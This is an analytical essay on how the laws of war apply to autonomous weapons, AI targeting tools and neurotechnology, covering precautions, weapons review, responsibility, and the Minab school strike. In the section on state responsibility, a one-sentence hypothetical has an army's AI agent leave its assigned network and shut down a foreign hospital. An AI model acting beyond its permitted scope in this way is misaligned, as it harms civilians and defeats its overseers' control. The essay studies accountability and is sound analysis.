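Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. Before an attack, those who plan or decide on it must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods to minimise civilian harm. They must give a warning where circumstances permit. An attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Armed forces can verify a target and cancel an attack only if someone is able to observe the target and intervene.

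When governments negotiated the protocol, they disagreed about who "those who plan or decide" were. Jensen recounts that Switzerland found the phrase ambiguous and feared it would burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors. Most delegations still wanted a single provision that would also cover close combat, where junior officers may have to decide. The duty can therefore fall on many people at once. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a non-binding study of how international law applies to cyber operations, gives the example of an operator who delivers code to a preset part of a network without knowing what the code does. That operator need only carry out the checks that are feasible in that position. But anyone who learns that the target is protected must take appropriate steps, whether or not they planned the attack.

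The duty to cancel an attack is hard to apply to weapons that nobody can recall. Under the timing condition from the first section, a missile without a data link has no *t*(transmit) short enough to prevent the harm. Jensen accepts that nobody can cancel the flight of a missile or a shell, and quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who trace the problem back to the first human who threw a rock in anger. For such weapons, the duty ends at launch. But Jensen also says that all autonomous weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, based on outside information or what their own sensors detect.

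He doesn't explain why a drone must meet a standard that a missile need not, but time supplies a good reason. Suppose civilian vehicles reach a target area at random, on average twice an hour. The chance that at least one arrives during a flight of *T* hours is

1 − e^(−2*T*)

This is about 1.7% for a shell that flies for 30 seconds and about 98% for a drone that searches for two hours. Gunners who check the area just before firing know nearly everything that will matter when the shell lands, but the drone's operators know almost nothing about conditions during its second hour. Giving up the power to cancel an attack therefore removes very little of the protection for civilians when a force fires the shell, but most of it when the force launches the drone.

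The phrase "if it becomes apparent" also leaves a loophole. Read alone, it would let a commander avoid the duty to cancel or suspend an attack by not watching the target area, for example by cutting the video link. The duty of constant care closes most of this loophole because it applies throughout the operation. According to Bobenrieth, her panel thought commanders must watch for signs that an AI system is behaving in unintended ways and decide in real time whether its use is still lawful.

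### When a cyber operation is an "attack"

Most of these rules apply only to attacks, which Article 49 defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". The drafters were thinking of bombs and bullets. Rain Liivoja's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (Lieber Institute, 2026) sets out the competing views of which cyber operations meet this definition. The last two columns of the table apply these views to the Viasat operation, which overwrote data in satellite modems, and to an imaginary operation that deletes a country's population register but leaves its computers working. In both cases, the assumption is that nobody expected the operation to injure people.

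| An operation is an attack if it | Support | Satellite modems | Population register |
|---|---|---|---|
| is reasonably expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy physical objects | All the Tallinn Manual's experts | No | No |
| causes a loss of function so serious that physical parts need replacing | Most of the experts | Disputed | No |
| disables a system, even without physical damage | A minority of the experts | Yes | No |
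| corrupts or destroys data, even if the system keeps working | Several states, more recently | Yes | Yes |

Whether the modems meet the replacement test is disputed. Viasat said they were not permanently unusable, but it replaced many of them because this was quicker. They meet the test if it is enough that replacing them was the sensible choice, but not if restoring service must have required new parts. Liivoja reports that Ukraine recently endorsed a combination of the two narrowest views, so it may have adopted a definition under which the operation against its own satellite service was not an attack.

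The United States uses another test. According to Bobenrieth, the Pentagon's Law of War Manual counts a cyber operation as an attack if causing the same effects by physical means would be a use of force under the law on when states may resort to war. She notes that both this test and the Tallinn Manual's depend on consequences, so it may not matter legally whether AI carried out the operation.

If an operation is not an attack, the bans on indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks do not apply, and neither do the duties to verify the target or to cancel the attack. The duty of constant care still applies, because it covers military operations in general. Jensen cites the official commentary, which defines military operations as any activities that armed forces carry out "with a view to combat". The Tallinn Manual's experts added that constant care requires awareness of the situation throughout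 a cyber operation, not only during its preparation. An army that releases code and stops watching it therefore risks breaching this duty, even under the narrowest definition of an attack. But constant care sets no limit on the amount of harm, so it is a weaker protection than proportionality.

Whether data is an "object" also affects operations that everyone agrees are attacks. Suppose an army burns out an enemy logistics server that also holds the tax records of 50,000 civilians. The server is a physical object, so this counts as an attack under every view in the table. If data is an object, the lost records count as damage to civilian objects, and the attacker must weigh them against the military advantage. If data is not an object, the attacker may ignore the lost records unless losing them would hurt people or damage something physical.

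Liivoja attributes the dispute over whether data is an "object" to technological change. The drafters in 1977 could hardly have predicted that digital data would become so valuable, so the word became contested only later. He considers a broad revision of the treaties unrealistic for now and expects the law to develop through national legislation, operational guidance and the positions that states publish. An army that wants to avoid the argument can treat civilian data as an object, but it would have to give up some targets.

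Medical systems may get a clearer rule sooner. The ICRC is developing a "digital emblem", an electronic counterpart of the red cross that would mark the computers and networks of medical units. It was tested in a cyber exercise in 2025, and a new phase began in July 2026 to prepare it for real use. Attackers will check for the emblem only if they can do so without revealing themselves. It would cover only the medical services that IHL specially protects, which leaves out much health data, and it can stop a worm only if the worm has been programmed to check for it.

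### Legal review of weapons that change

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances". The United States is not a party, but Bobenrieth says it reviews weapons under its own policies. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires a legal review before the department buys or modifies one.

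States do not have to publish their legal reviews, or even report that they carry them out. Only a small minority are known to have a regular procedure, though others may conduct reviews without disclosing them. Jensen relies heavily on legal review to keep unlawful autonomous weapons out of use, but concedes that states do not always strictly observe the duty to conduct them. This weakens his case considerably, because several of his answers to critics depend on a review catching the problem.

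Yang calls Article 36 a duty of conduct, meaning states must carry out a review but have some discretion over how. It is unsettled whether the review covers only the prototype of an autonomous weapon or also later versions, and whether it extends to the software and even the training data. Lawyers also debate whether a weapon fails the review if it would violate international law other than IHL, though the text seems fairly clear that it does, since it refers to "any other rule of international law applicable" to the state.

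The questions about later versions are the most troublesome. Suppose a drone's recognition software is updated on the first of each month, and a proper review takes six weeks. The review of January's version ends in mid-February, when February's version is already in use. If the force installs each update at once, its lawyers will never have finished reviewing the software it fights with. Waiting for them means using software that is at least six weeks old and may not recognise camouflage the enemy has adopted since. Jensen expects follow-up reviews for weapons that change or learn on the battlefield, but a weapon that adjusts itself during a mission changes faster than lawyers can review it.

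Reviewers could instead approve a range of behaviour. They might clear a drone for use against armoured vehicles outside towns, and let engineers install updates that pass agreed tests. Any update that failed a test or added a new kind of target would go back to the lawyers. This seems the only practical way to review software that changes monthly, but the legal finding is then only as reliable as the tests, and most people overestimate how much 300 trials without a failure prove.

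Some tools may escape review because nobody classes them as weapons. Bobenrieth points out that, under the Law of War Manual, not all cyber capabilities are weapons, so some may not go through the same review as weapons. Targeting software such as Maven could escape review in a similar way under national policies that cover only weapons. Article 36 is broader because it also covers means and methods of warfare. Koecke's claim that a review must cover a soldier, a brain-computer interface and a gun together relies on the same idea, that reviewers should examine whatever produces the attack.

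### A drone over a road

An invented case shows how the rules fit together. At 6:00 a commander launches a loitering drone to search a stretch of road for armoured vehicles until 8:00. Staff have watched the road since midnight and seen no civilian traffic. At 6:40 people start leaving a nearby town, and from then on one civilian vehicle a minute passes under the drone, which mistakes 1% of such vehicles for military ones. If it finds no real target, 80 civilian vehicles pass before the search ends. The chance that it attacks one of them is

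1 − 0.99^80 ≈ 55%

The legal review, if there was one, may have approved the drone only for roads without civilian traffic. In that case, the commander was within the approval at 6:00, but the drone was outside it by 6:40. If the approval had no such condition, the reviewers probably missed one of the "circumstances" that Article 36 required them to consider.

The launch itself probably complied with the rule of distinction. The drone could be directed at armoured vehicles on an empty road, so it was not an indiscriminate weapon there.

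Proportionality depends on what the commander should have expected at launch. If the road had been deserted for days, the expected civilian harm was close to zero. If traffic started at 6:40 every morning, six hours of watching at night was weak evidence that the road would stay empty, and the commander should have included the 80 vehicles in the estimate. Assuming four people per vehicle and no survivors in any vehicle hit, the expected harm would be about 2.2 civilian deaths, to be weighed against the chance of destroying one armoured vehicle.

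Compliance with the duty to take feasible precautions depends mostly on the commander's choices before launch. A 30-minute search would have ended before the first family drove past. A drone with a video link, or two short flights with a fresh look at the road in between, might have done the same job. If such options were available and would have worked about as well, choosing the two-hour drone without a link would be hard to justify under that duty, even if no civilians appeared.

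If the drone has a working link, the commander must suspend the attack once the traffic is known. Suppose the staff take three minutes to notice the vehicles and four to decide. By then seven vehicles have passed, and the chance of a wrongful attack so far is about 7%. Even this fairly slow response avoids most of the risk, because the risk builds up over 80 minutes. If the staff notice the traffic but let the search continue, they violate the duty to cancel.

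If an enemy jammer has cut the link, the operators cannot cancel the attack. The law can hardly require the impossible, but they must still take what care they can, such as broadcasting a warning or asking troops near the town to stop the traffic. Whether anyone broke the law then depends mainly on the decision to launch and on whether jamming was likely. Where jamming is routine, a commander who relies on the link does not really have a plan for cancelling the attack.

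It is quite possible that a family died without anyone violating the rules. The evacuation and the jamming may both have been complete surprises, and perhaps no shorter search would have been useful. Lawyers disagree about whether the law is adequate in such a case.

### Whether losing control is a violation

On one view, loss of control is not in itself a violation. Queguiner, writing in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, describes the precautions as clear standards of conduct, which negotiators worded flexibly because mistakes are inevitable. An attacker who met the standard has complied, whatever the outcome. Jensen adds that nothing in the rules makes human control a separate duty. He quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that human control can be a useful means of applying the law but should not be "an end in itself". Some governments defend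 this reading in the talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). According to a UN transcript, Turkey told the expert group there that references to control in the group's final report create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control.

On the other view, deploying a weapon one cannot control is itself a violation, whether or not it hits a civilian. Supporters can cite the ban on weapons with uncontrollable effects and the duty to choose means that spare civilians. Yang adds that a state breaches its duty of legal review if it fields an autonomous weapon it has not adequately tested or reviewed. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a December draft by the CCW's expert group, says that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" for autonomous weapons to comply with IHL. The draft thus requires control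 but does not specify how much each context calls for.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that a person who deploys an AI agent must foresee the kind of harm it may do, but not exactly how it will happen, so the agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk and does not excuse the harm. This argument concerns civil liability for negligence, which does not govern attacks in war. But under the same reasoning, if a drone was known to hit buses sometimes, a commander could not excuse a strike on one by saying that nobody could have predicted which bus it would hit.

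The two views agree on some cases. Someone who holds the first can accept that a commander who knows a weapon will stray, and launches it beside a market, has failed to take precautions. Someone who holds the second would not normally call a jammed fin a war crime. They disagree mainly about ignorance, for example when a force has tested a weapon too little to know its error rate. The first view holds that the commander had no particular reason to expect harm, while the second treats not knowing as itself the failure. The text supports the second view where better testing was feasible, because a duty to do everything feasible to verify a target means little if the attacker does not know how well the weapon recognises one. It supports the first where nobody could have learned more in time.

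States have not settled whether existing law requires human control over attacks. Jensen reports that Greece and Germany think it requires some human control over selecting and attacking targets, while Britain has said that direct human involvement in every detailed action may be neither practical nor desirable. Anews reports that in October 2026, 163 states called in a United Nations committee for negotiations on an instrument, and that in November the CCW's parties gave their expert group two more years to draft one, without deciding whether it would be binding. The call for negotiations shows that many states don't trust the existing rules to be enough on their own, but it doesn't prove that present law has a gap, since states often write down rules that they think already exist.

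### Whether AI could improve compliance

Jensen thinks the focus on human control could leave civilians worse off. He wants the legal standard to be the "best application possible" of the rules, rather than the best that humans can manage. Ney likewise argued that autonomy makes weapons more accurate and precise. Software could help with almost every duty discussed here. It could check targets against current maps. It could also list several bridges whose destruction would have the same effect, so that planners could pick the one with the fewest people nearby, as Article 57(3) requires.

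The evidence for this is thin. Jensen and Ney reason from what the technology could do, and neither measures civilian harm. Only one unnamed person reports that Maven's new checking functions have succeeded, but older figures put Maven's accuracy well below that of human analysts. In its *Frequently asked questions* (2026) on military AI, the ICRC takes the view that new technologies of warfare often increase the risks to civilians instead of making battlefields safer. No armed force is known to have published a comparison of similar attacks with and without the software, which would settle the question.

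What counts as "feasible" in verifying a target depends on the tools available. If a program that reliably flags schools becomes cheap and quick to use, an attacker who has it but doesn't use it will struggle to claim that they did everything feasible to verify the target. Good AI would therefore raise the legal standard for the forces that own it, while a poorer enemy could still lawfully check targets with binoculars.

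Making each attack more accurate may not reduce the total harm. Suppose a force makes 100 attacks a month and 4% hit the wrong target, causing four mistakes. New software halves the error rate to 2% but also lets the force make 300 attacks a month, so it now makes six mistakes a month. Because the rules on attacks apply to each attack separately, the force's compliance has improved by that measure even though more civilians are dying.

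## Who is responsible when control fails

If an attack breaks these rules, the state, the commander and the people who planned or launched it may all be held responsible. The legal test is different for each, so a state can owe compensation for a strike even if no court could convict anyone for it.

### What a state answers for

A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The usual statement of this rule is in the 2001 articles on state responsibility by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Under the articles, whatever a state's armed forces do in that capacity counts as the state's conduct, even if they exceed their authority or disobey orders. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I similarly makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces".

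When a member of the armed forces launches a drone, the launch is an act of the state, even if the drone then ignores its settings. The fact that a drone is not a person doesn't change this. Similarly, if an army's AI agent leaves its assigned network and shuts down a foreign hospital, the army can't avoid attribution by showing that it told the agent not to.

It is harder to show that a state broke the law. Many of the rules on attacks are duties to take care, and a force that took all feasible care has not broken them. A state could also plead force majeure, an unforeseen event beyond its control that made it materially impossible to comply. The plea fails if the state helped cause the situation or had accepted the risk, as a state usually has if it fields a weapon it knows to be unpredictable. But a state could still escape responsibility for a fault that no feasible test would have found.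 By contrast, under a 1972 convention on space objects, a state that launches a satellite must pay for any damage it does on the ground, however careful the state was.

The state responsible owes full reparation. Human Rights Watch points out that it must also investigate its own forces and prosecute them where appropriate. Victims may find it hard to make a state pay. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with the Aegis defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

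### Whether a machine can be a subordinate

Commanders can be criminally liable for crimes their subordinates commit. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), prosecutors must show that the commander had effective control over the forces and knew, or should have known, that they were committing or about to commit crimes. They must also show that the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable steps to prevent the crimes, or to punish or report them. The United States, Russia, Israel and Iran have not joined the treaty, but customary law contains a similar rule.

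Command responsibility, which holds commanders liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, is hard to apply to AI agents. An agent resembles a subordinate in some ways, since it receives a goal, chooses its own steps and may exceed its instructions. But a crime requires a guilty mind, and no court has found one in a machine. If an autonomous drone kills a family, the drone has committed no crime that its commander failed to prevent. The duty to punish makes little sense either, because retraining an agent repairs it but doesn't punish it.

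Lawyers treat a drone as a weapon and the commander as its user, which makes conviction harder. A general who should have known that a platoon was shooting prisoners, and did nothing, may be guilty of a war crime, but one who should have known that a fleet of drones was killing civilians is probably not, unless prosecutors can prove that the general knew or at least consciously took the risk. Judges cannot simply apply command responsibility to machines, because Article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids them to extend the definition of a crime by analogy.

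The commander is still responsible for the drone's human operators. If they see the drone attacking civilian cars and deliberately let it continue, they may be committing a crime that the commander has to stop.

### Intent, recklessness and honest mistake

An individual commits a war crime only with the required state of mind. Under the ICC's default rule, in Article 30, the accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it would happen in the ordinary course of events. The court's judges have read the second option as requiring virtual certainty. For attacks on civilians, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk. Human Rights Watch likewise describes war crimes as serious violations committed deliberately or recklessly.

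The table applies both standards to an officer who approves a strike on a building that turns out to be a school.

| The officer | Guilty under the ICC's default rule? | Guilty if recklessness is enough? |
|---|---|---|
| knows it is a school in normal use | Yes | Yes |
| realises that it may well be a school and does not check | Probably not | Yes |
| never considers this, though a careful officer would have | No | No |
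| checks properly and is misled by a false record | No | No |

An honest mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required state of mind. The mistake does not have to be reasonable, but if it is absurd, judges may not believe the accused really made it.

The US military has tended towards the narrower standard. In 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building the Taliban had seized. They destroyed the hospital and killed 42 people. General Joseph Votel, then head of Centcom, said that the term "war crime" is typically reserved for intentional acts. Sixteen service members faced administrative discipline, and none faced criminal charges.

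This part of the law rewards ignorance. If a force has tested a drone thoroughly and found that it often attacks buses, an officer who sends it to a bus route has knowingly taken that risk. If the force skipped the tests, the officer can truthfully say that nobody knew. Courts can sometimes treat people who deliberately avoid learning the truth as if they knew it, but prosecutors would have to show that the officer suspected the problem and chose not to look, not just that testing was skipped to save time or money.

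### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in his 2007 article *Killer Robots* that nobody could fairly be blamed for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does.

1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. A sufficiently autonomous weapon makes choices that its makers and users neither determine nor can predict.
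3. The programmers are not responsible for those choices, at least if they warned of the weapon's limits.
4. The commander is not responsible either, because the orders did not determine what the weapon chose.
5. The weapon cannot be responsible, because nothing anyone could do to it would count as punishment.

Nobody is therefore responsible, which makes using the weapon unjust. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for a commander to control them fully but cannot bear full responsibility themselves.

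He had in mind machines that learn from experience and form their own plans, which current drones barely do. Engineers who build a drone that compares images with a target profile may know that it mistakes tractors for tanks, but not which tractor it will hit. The second premise is therefore only partly true of today's weapons. It is truer of AI agents, which choose their own steps.

A common reply, which denies the fourth premise, is that the commander is culpable for deploying the weapon. A commander who knowingly releases an unpredictable weapon is responsible for the risk, just as someone who fires blindly into a crowd is responsible without choosing a victim. Blycha and colleagues' argument that unpredictability is itself a foreseeable danger, made about negligence, supports this reply. Sparrow anticipated it. He accepts that commanders are responsible for artillery that may miss, but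 thinks holding them responsible becomes less fair as the weapon makes more of its own choices.

The reply seems right when the risk was unreasonable, but if the risk was reasonable, the commander did nothing wrong and there is still nobody to blame for the deaths. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), would accept that outcome. They reject the first premise and argue that the weapon should be judged by whether it distributes risk fairly, for instance by not exposing civilians to more danger than they would otherwise face. People already accept something like this with bridges, which occasionally collapse even though every engineer worked carefully. The comparison is weaker in war, because the people under the drone did not choose to have it there and do not benefit from it.

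Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), replies that responsibility is shared among developers, commanders and the civilian leaders above them. He denies the third and fourth premises as Sparrow uses them. Programmers and commanders may each be partly responsible even if neither controlled the outcome alone. This describes well how military organisations work, but it doesn't help prosecutors much. A court cannot combine five people's minor carelessness into one war crime, because at least one of them must have had the required state of mind.

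Others say that state responsibility fills the gap. This rejects Sparrow's first premise if he means that a particular person must be responsible. State responsibility works well for compensation, because the state can pay for a destroyed house whether or not anyone was at fault. It does less to deter individuals, because the money comes from taxpayers and the officer who took the risk may still be promoted.

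Together, the replies answer much of Sparrow's moral argument, at least for weapons whose faults people can roughly foresee. They do not close the gap in criminal law, but that gap is much older than autonomous weapons. Nobody stood trial for the Kunduz attack, although people chose the building and fired on it.

### A shot nobody decided to fire

Criminal law normally requires a voluntary act. If a seizure makes a soldier fire a rifle, the law does not treat the shot as the soldier's act. Koecke's Mode B gun raises the same problem because the soldier's involuntary brain response triggers it.

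In 1956 New York's highest court ruled that a driver with epilepsy could stand trial after his car killed four children during a seizure, because he had chosen to drive alone knowing that he might have one. By the same reasoning, the relevant act with a Mode B gun is switching it on. The soldier also accepted an instruction about what to look for, so the response is less like a spasm than it first appears.

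The soldier's state of mind then has to be judged at the moment of switching on, and what the soldier knew about the device's errors becomes decisive. With the imaginary device from the neurotechnology section, if 1% of images show a target, about 85% of alarms are false. If each alarm fires a shot and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the first three shots is wrong is

1 − 0.15³ ≈ 99.7%

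A soldier who knew how often the gun raised false alarms could hardly claim to be surprised when it shot the wrong target. Many of the false alarms might be rocks or bushes, but in a crowded street a large share would be civilians, and a soldier who switched the gun on there would come close to knowing that it would hit one. A soldier who had heard only the maker's claim of 95% accuracy might have made an honest mistake, and the people who approved the gun knowing the real figures would be more obvious candidates for blame.

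Responsibility is easier to assign when an active brain-computer interface works, because the soldier fires by imagining the press of a button, which is a deliberate act. If the decoder misreads the soldier's brain activity, or an enemy inserts a false command, the resulting shot is not the soldier's act.

A court might treat brain stimulation that alters judgement like intoxication. The Rome Statute excuses a person whose intoxication destroyed their ability to understand or control what they were doing, unless they became intoxicated voluntarily and knew or disregarded the risk of committing a crime. Few devices are likely to impair anyone that completely. After an American F-16 pilot killed four Canadian soldiers in Afghanistan in 2002, his lawyers argued that amphetamines issued by the Air Force might have impaired his judgement. The Air Force still found him guilty of dereliction of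 duty, reprimanded him and fined him $5,672. If a commander ordered the stimulation, that would strengthen the soldier's excuse and weaken the commander's.

### What the UN mission found at Minab

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of experts that reports to the UN Human Rights Council, published its findings on the Minab strike on 17 September 2026. According to Common Dreams' *UN Experts Say US War Crimes Likely in Iran School, Sports Complex*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, because the attack was indiscriminate and killed or injured civilians. It found no evidence that the school was used for military purposes. It considered that the failure to update the target database and verify the building "went beyond mere negligence", and that the United States attacked "while being aware of a substantial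 risk of striking a civilian object". It also cited statements by the president and the defence secretary as signs that they had given less priority to protecting civilians.

"Reasonable grounds" is a fairly low standard of proof. SABC News' *US may have committed 'war crimes' in Iran* describes it as a credible basis for the allegation that warrants further investigation. At the ICC, reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed a crime are enough for an arrest warrant, but a trial requires "substantial grounds" and a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (Le Poidevin, 2026) notes that fact-finding missions are not judicial bodies and cannot start criminal cases, though courts may use their findings.

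The mission's chair, Sara Hossain, told the council that the mission had no access to Iran and that its findings captured only part of the violations, according to UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026). For the whole report, which also covers Iran's killing of protesters, the mission interviewed 73 witnesses and examined satellite images, videos and 75 documents from the Iranian government. The United States did not answer its requests for information.

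The US has come closer to refusing responsibility than to denying the findings in detail. The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026) reports that in March President Trump suggested Iran might have carried out the attack on the school, because "other nations have Tomahawks". In June he said nobody had attacked it on purpose. After the UN mission reported, the Pentagon declined to comment and said its own investigation was continuing. A White House spokeswoman said Iran was the only party to the conflict that had committed war crimes. Centcom has specifically denied striking the city of Lamerd, where the mission also found a US war crime. But the newsletter *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Centcom's commander said in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the Minab strike with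 an American missile.

The mission's choice of crime is open to dispute. The missiles apparently hit the building planners had selected, so "indiscriminate" is not the obvious word. For Israel's 2025 air strikes on Evin prison in Tehran, the same mission found reasonable grounds for a different crime, "intentionally directing attacks against a civilian object" (Al-Monitor, 2026). That charge would not fit Minab if the planners believed the school was a naval building. The mission presumably reasoned that a strike on a building nobody has properly verified is not directed at a military objective. Rona (2026) thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case, writing in Lawfare in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*. Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this body of law cannot give the public the quick legal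 clarity it wants after such attacks.

### The three tests at Minab

State responsibility is the easiest to establish. If American forces fired the missiles, the attack is attributable to the United States, even if staff ignored their own procedures. The machines followed their instructions. The United States could still argue that it had made all feasible checks, but the school had a website, and its painted walls had been visible in satellite images for years. Human Rights Watch concluded in March that the strike broke the laws of war whether or not anyone meant to hit a school.

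Individual guilt is much less certain. The mission attributes awareness of the risk to "the US", but a criminal court would have to determine which people were aware, and it could not convict anyone by combining one person's knowledge with another's decision. The analyst who recorded changes at the site in 2019 apparently knew something was wrong but did not order the strike. The officers who approved it may never have seen the analyst's note.

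The alerts described by CNN could change this, because commanders reportedly saw them and set them aside. How much they prove depends on how specific they were. Suppose 300 targets carried an alert about old data, and each had a 1% chance of being civilian. An officer who approved one of them took a 1% risk. A commander who waved all 300 through faced a chance of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

that at least one was civilian. That commander looks much more reckless than the officer, although neither knew about the school. An alert that named the school's site and said the building might have changed use would be far stronger evidence against anyone who read it.

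Precedent favours the officers. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, a committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor thought that the aircrew was not responsible for being given the wrong target, and that it was inappropriate to blame senior leaders because another agency had given them wrong information. The CIA dismissed one employee and reprimanded several others. Centcom staff could similarly blame the Defense Intelligence Agency's records, but that defence would be weaker for anyone who had read a warning that the records were out of date.

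Under command responsibility, superiors can be liable for failing to prevent a crime only if a subordinate committed one. If the commanders set the alerts aside themselves, prosecutors would more naturally charge them for ordering the strike. A superior who learned of a crime only later would still have to make sure that someone investigated it. The Pentagon has opened what the army calls a 15-6 investigation, which can lead to discipline, but Prospect's *The US guided missile attack on a school in Minab* (2026) expresses doubt that it will end in sanctions against individuals.

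A trial abroad is unlikely. The ICC could act only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the case, and the United States has a veto there. Iran could not limit its acceptance to American conduct, so accepting might also expose its own officials to charges over the killing of protesters.

### When nobody recorded whether AI was used

The three tests require different records. Missile fragments and flight data may be enough to show that a state carried out an attack. To convict an officer, prosecutors need to know what was on the screen, which warnings appeared and whether the officer opened the underlying file. To convict a superior, they need to know what information the superior received and when. Without those records, an inquiry may be unable to determine what mistake was made, even if it can identify the missile.

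In February 2024 US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and a Centcom official told Bloomberg that AI had helped to find targets. When the US military was later asked whether it had used AI in particular strikes in Iraq that year, it reportedly answered that it had no way of knowing. That answer may well be honest. If software has sorted the images, ranked the targets and summarised the reports, staff may not think of any one strike as an AI strike, and they may not have had to record that AI was used.

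Without a record of which strikes used AI, investigators cannot even tell whether the software makes strikes safer. Suppose a force makes 100 strikes, half of them with AI, and five hit civilians. If all five used AI, the error rate was 10% with AI and zero without it. If none did, the rates are reversed, but the totals are the same in both cases.

Investigators may also be unable to repeat what the software did. Maven has replaced Claude since the Minab strike, so anyone who wanted to test its advice would need the old model, the same data and the same question. Even then, the answer might differ from the original.

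Missing records can also hurt innocent officers. An officer who rejected a bad recommendation and was overruled would have no proof, and neither would one who honestly relied on a false summary. Superiors could blame either officer, or the software, and nobody could check whether the blame was fair.

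## Measures for keeping control and their limits

With better records, people could answer many of these questions, but only after the harm. Other measures work earlier, by making a weapon more predictable, keeping its effects small or giving people time to step in. They all require a force to give up something it wanted from the technology, usually speed, reach or the ability to fight without a radio link.

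### Fewer kinds of target and fresh tests

A weapon's behaviour is easier to predict if it is allowed to attack only a few kinds of object. Engineers can test a drone that hunts only tanks against the objects it is most likely to mistake for them, such as tractors and excavators. They cannot do this for a drone that hunts "vehicles the enemy is using", because a camera cannot show who owns a van. In 2023, the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons recommended limits on target types, duration and scope, as well as training for operators, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

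A drone with a narrow target profile is less useful militarily because it will not attack soldiers in pickup trucks or on motorcycles, and an enemy who learns of the limit will use more of both. The profile also does not protect civilians near a permitted target, and it limits the weapon only if the weapon cannot loosen it. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the expert group to keep a safeguard under which only a human could change a system's targets and mission settings.

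A force that cannot repeat all its flight tests after every software update can run each new version on stored recordings, including every mistake it knows about, and then give the update to a few units first. Suppose an update introduces a fault that appears in 2% of uses. The chance of seeing it at least once in the first 100 uses is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

Those 100 uses would produce about two failures. If the force had given the update to everyone and used it 5,000 times before noticing the problem, it would have had about 100 failures. But most units spend another week with software that the enemy's newest camouflage may fool. The method fails if nobody sees what the drones hit, because then nobody can count the failures. The method also exposes the people under the first 100 flights to the untested version. The force could fly those missions where no civilians live, but it would then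 miss the faults that appear only among civilians.

### Smaller areas and shorter searches

Limits on area and time confine a weapon's effects. Suppose staff send a drone to search 40 square kilometres of farmland for two hours. On average, 0.5 civilian vehicles and 0.05 military ones appear in each square kilometre every hour. If the drone sees them all and searches to the end, the number it meets is

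vehicles met = rate per km² per hour × area × hours

That gives 0.5 × 40 × 2 = 40 civilian vehicles and 0.05 × 40 × 2 = 4 military ones. The table compares this with two shorter searches of a quarter of the area.

| Search | Civilian vehicles met | Targets met | Chance of meeting any target | Civilian vehicles per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km² for 2 hours | 40 | 4 | 98% | 10 |
| Any 10 km² for 30 minutes | 2.5 | 0.25 | 22% | 10 |
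| A well-chosen 10 km² for 30 minutes | 1 | 0.6 | 45% | 1.7 |

In the second row, the drone meets one-sixteenth as many civilian vehicles, but also one-sixteenth as many targets. A force that flew 16 such missions to meet as many targets as before would again meet 40 civilian vehicles. Tight limits therefore reduce the risk of each launch but not of the whole campaign, unless staff have some idea where targets are likely to be.

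In the last row they do. Scouts have found a track that carries 60% of the area's military traffic and 10% of its civilian traffic. About seven flights there would encounter as many targets as the original search, but about seven civilian vehicles instead of 40. This requires scouts and more launches, and any one flight has a good chance of finding nothing.

An area limit works only while the drone can determine its position accurately. If an enemy jams or fakes the satellite signals used for navigation, the drone may cross the boundary without detecting the error. A time limit is more robust because the drone can carry its own clock. It also roughly limits the area, since a drone that flies at 100 km/h for 30 minutes cannot get more than 50 km from its launch point.

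### Time and evidence for the person who checks

A headquarters can protect its reviewers' time by setting a minimum review time for each target. If ten reviewers must each spend at least 15 minutes on a target, they can approve no more than 40 targets an hour, however many the software proposes. The screen can also show the source and date of each record beside the label, so that reviewers notice when an entry is twelve years old. Reviewers can also be asked to record their own judgement before they see the software's.

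The conditions in which soldiers work make these rules hard to follow. In *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* (Gault, 2026), Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's legal team on warfare, says that people trust systems more when they are tired, stressed or in a hurry.

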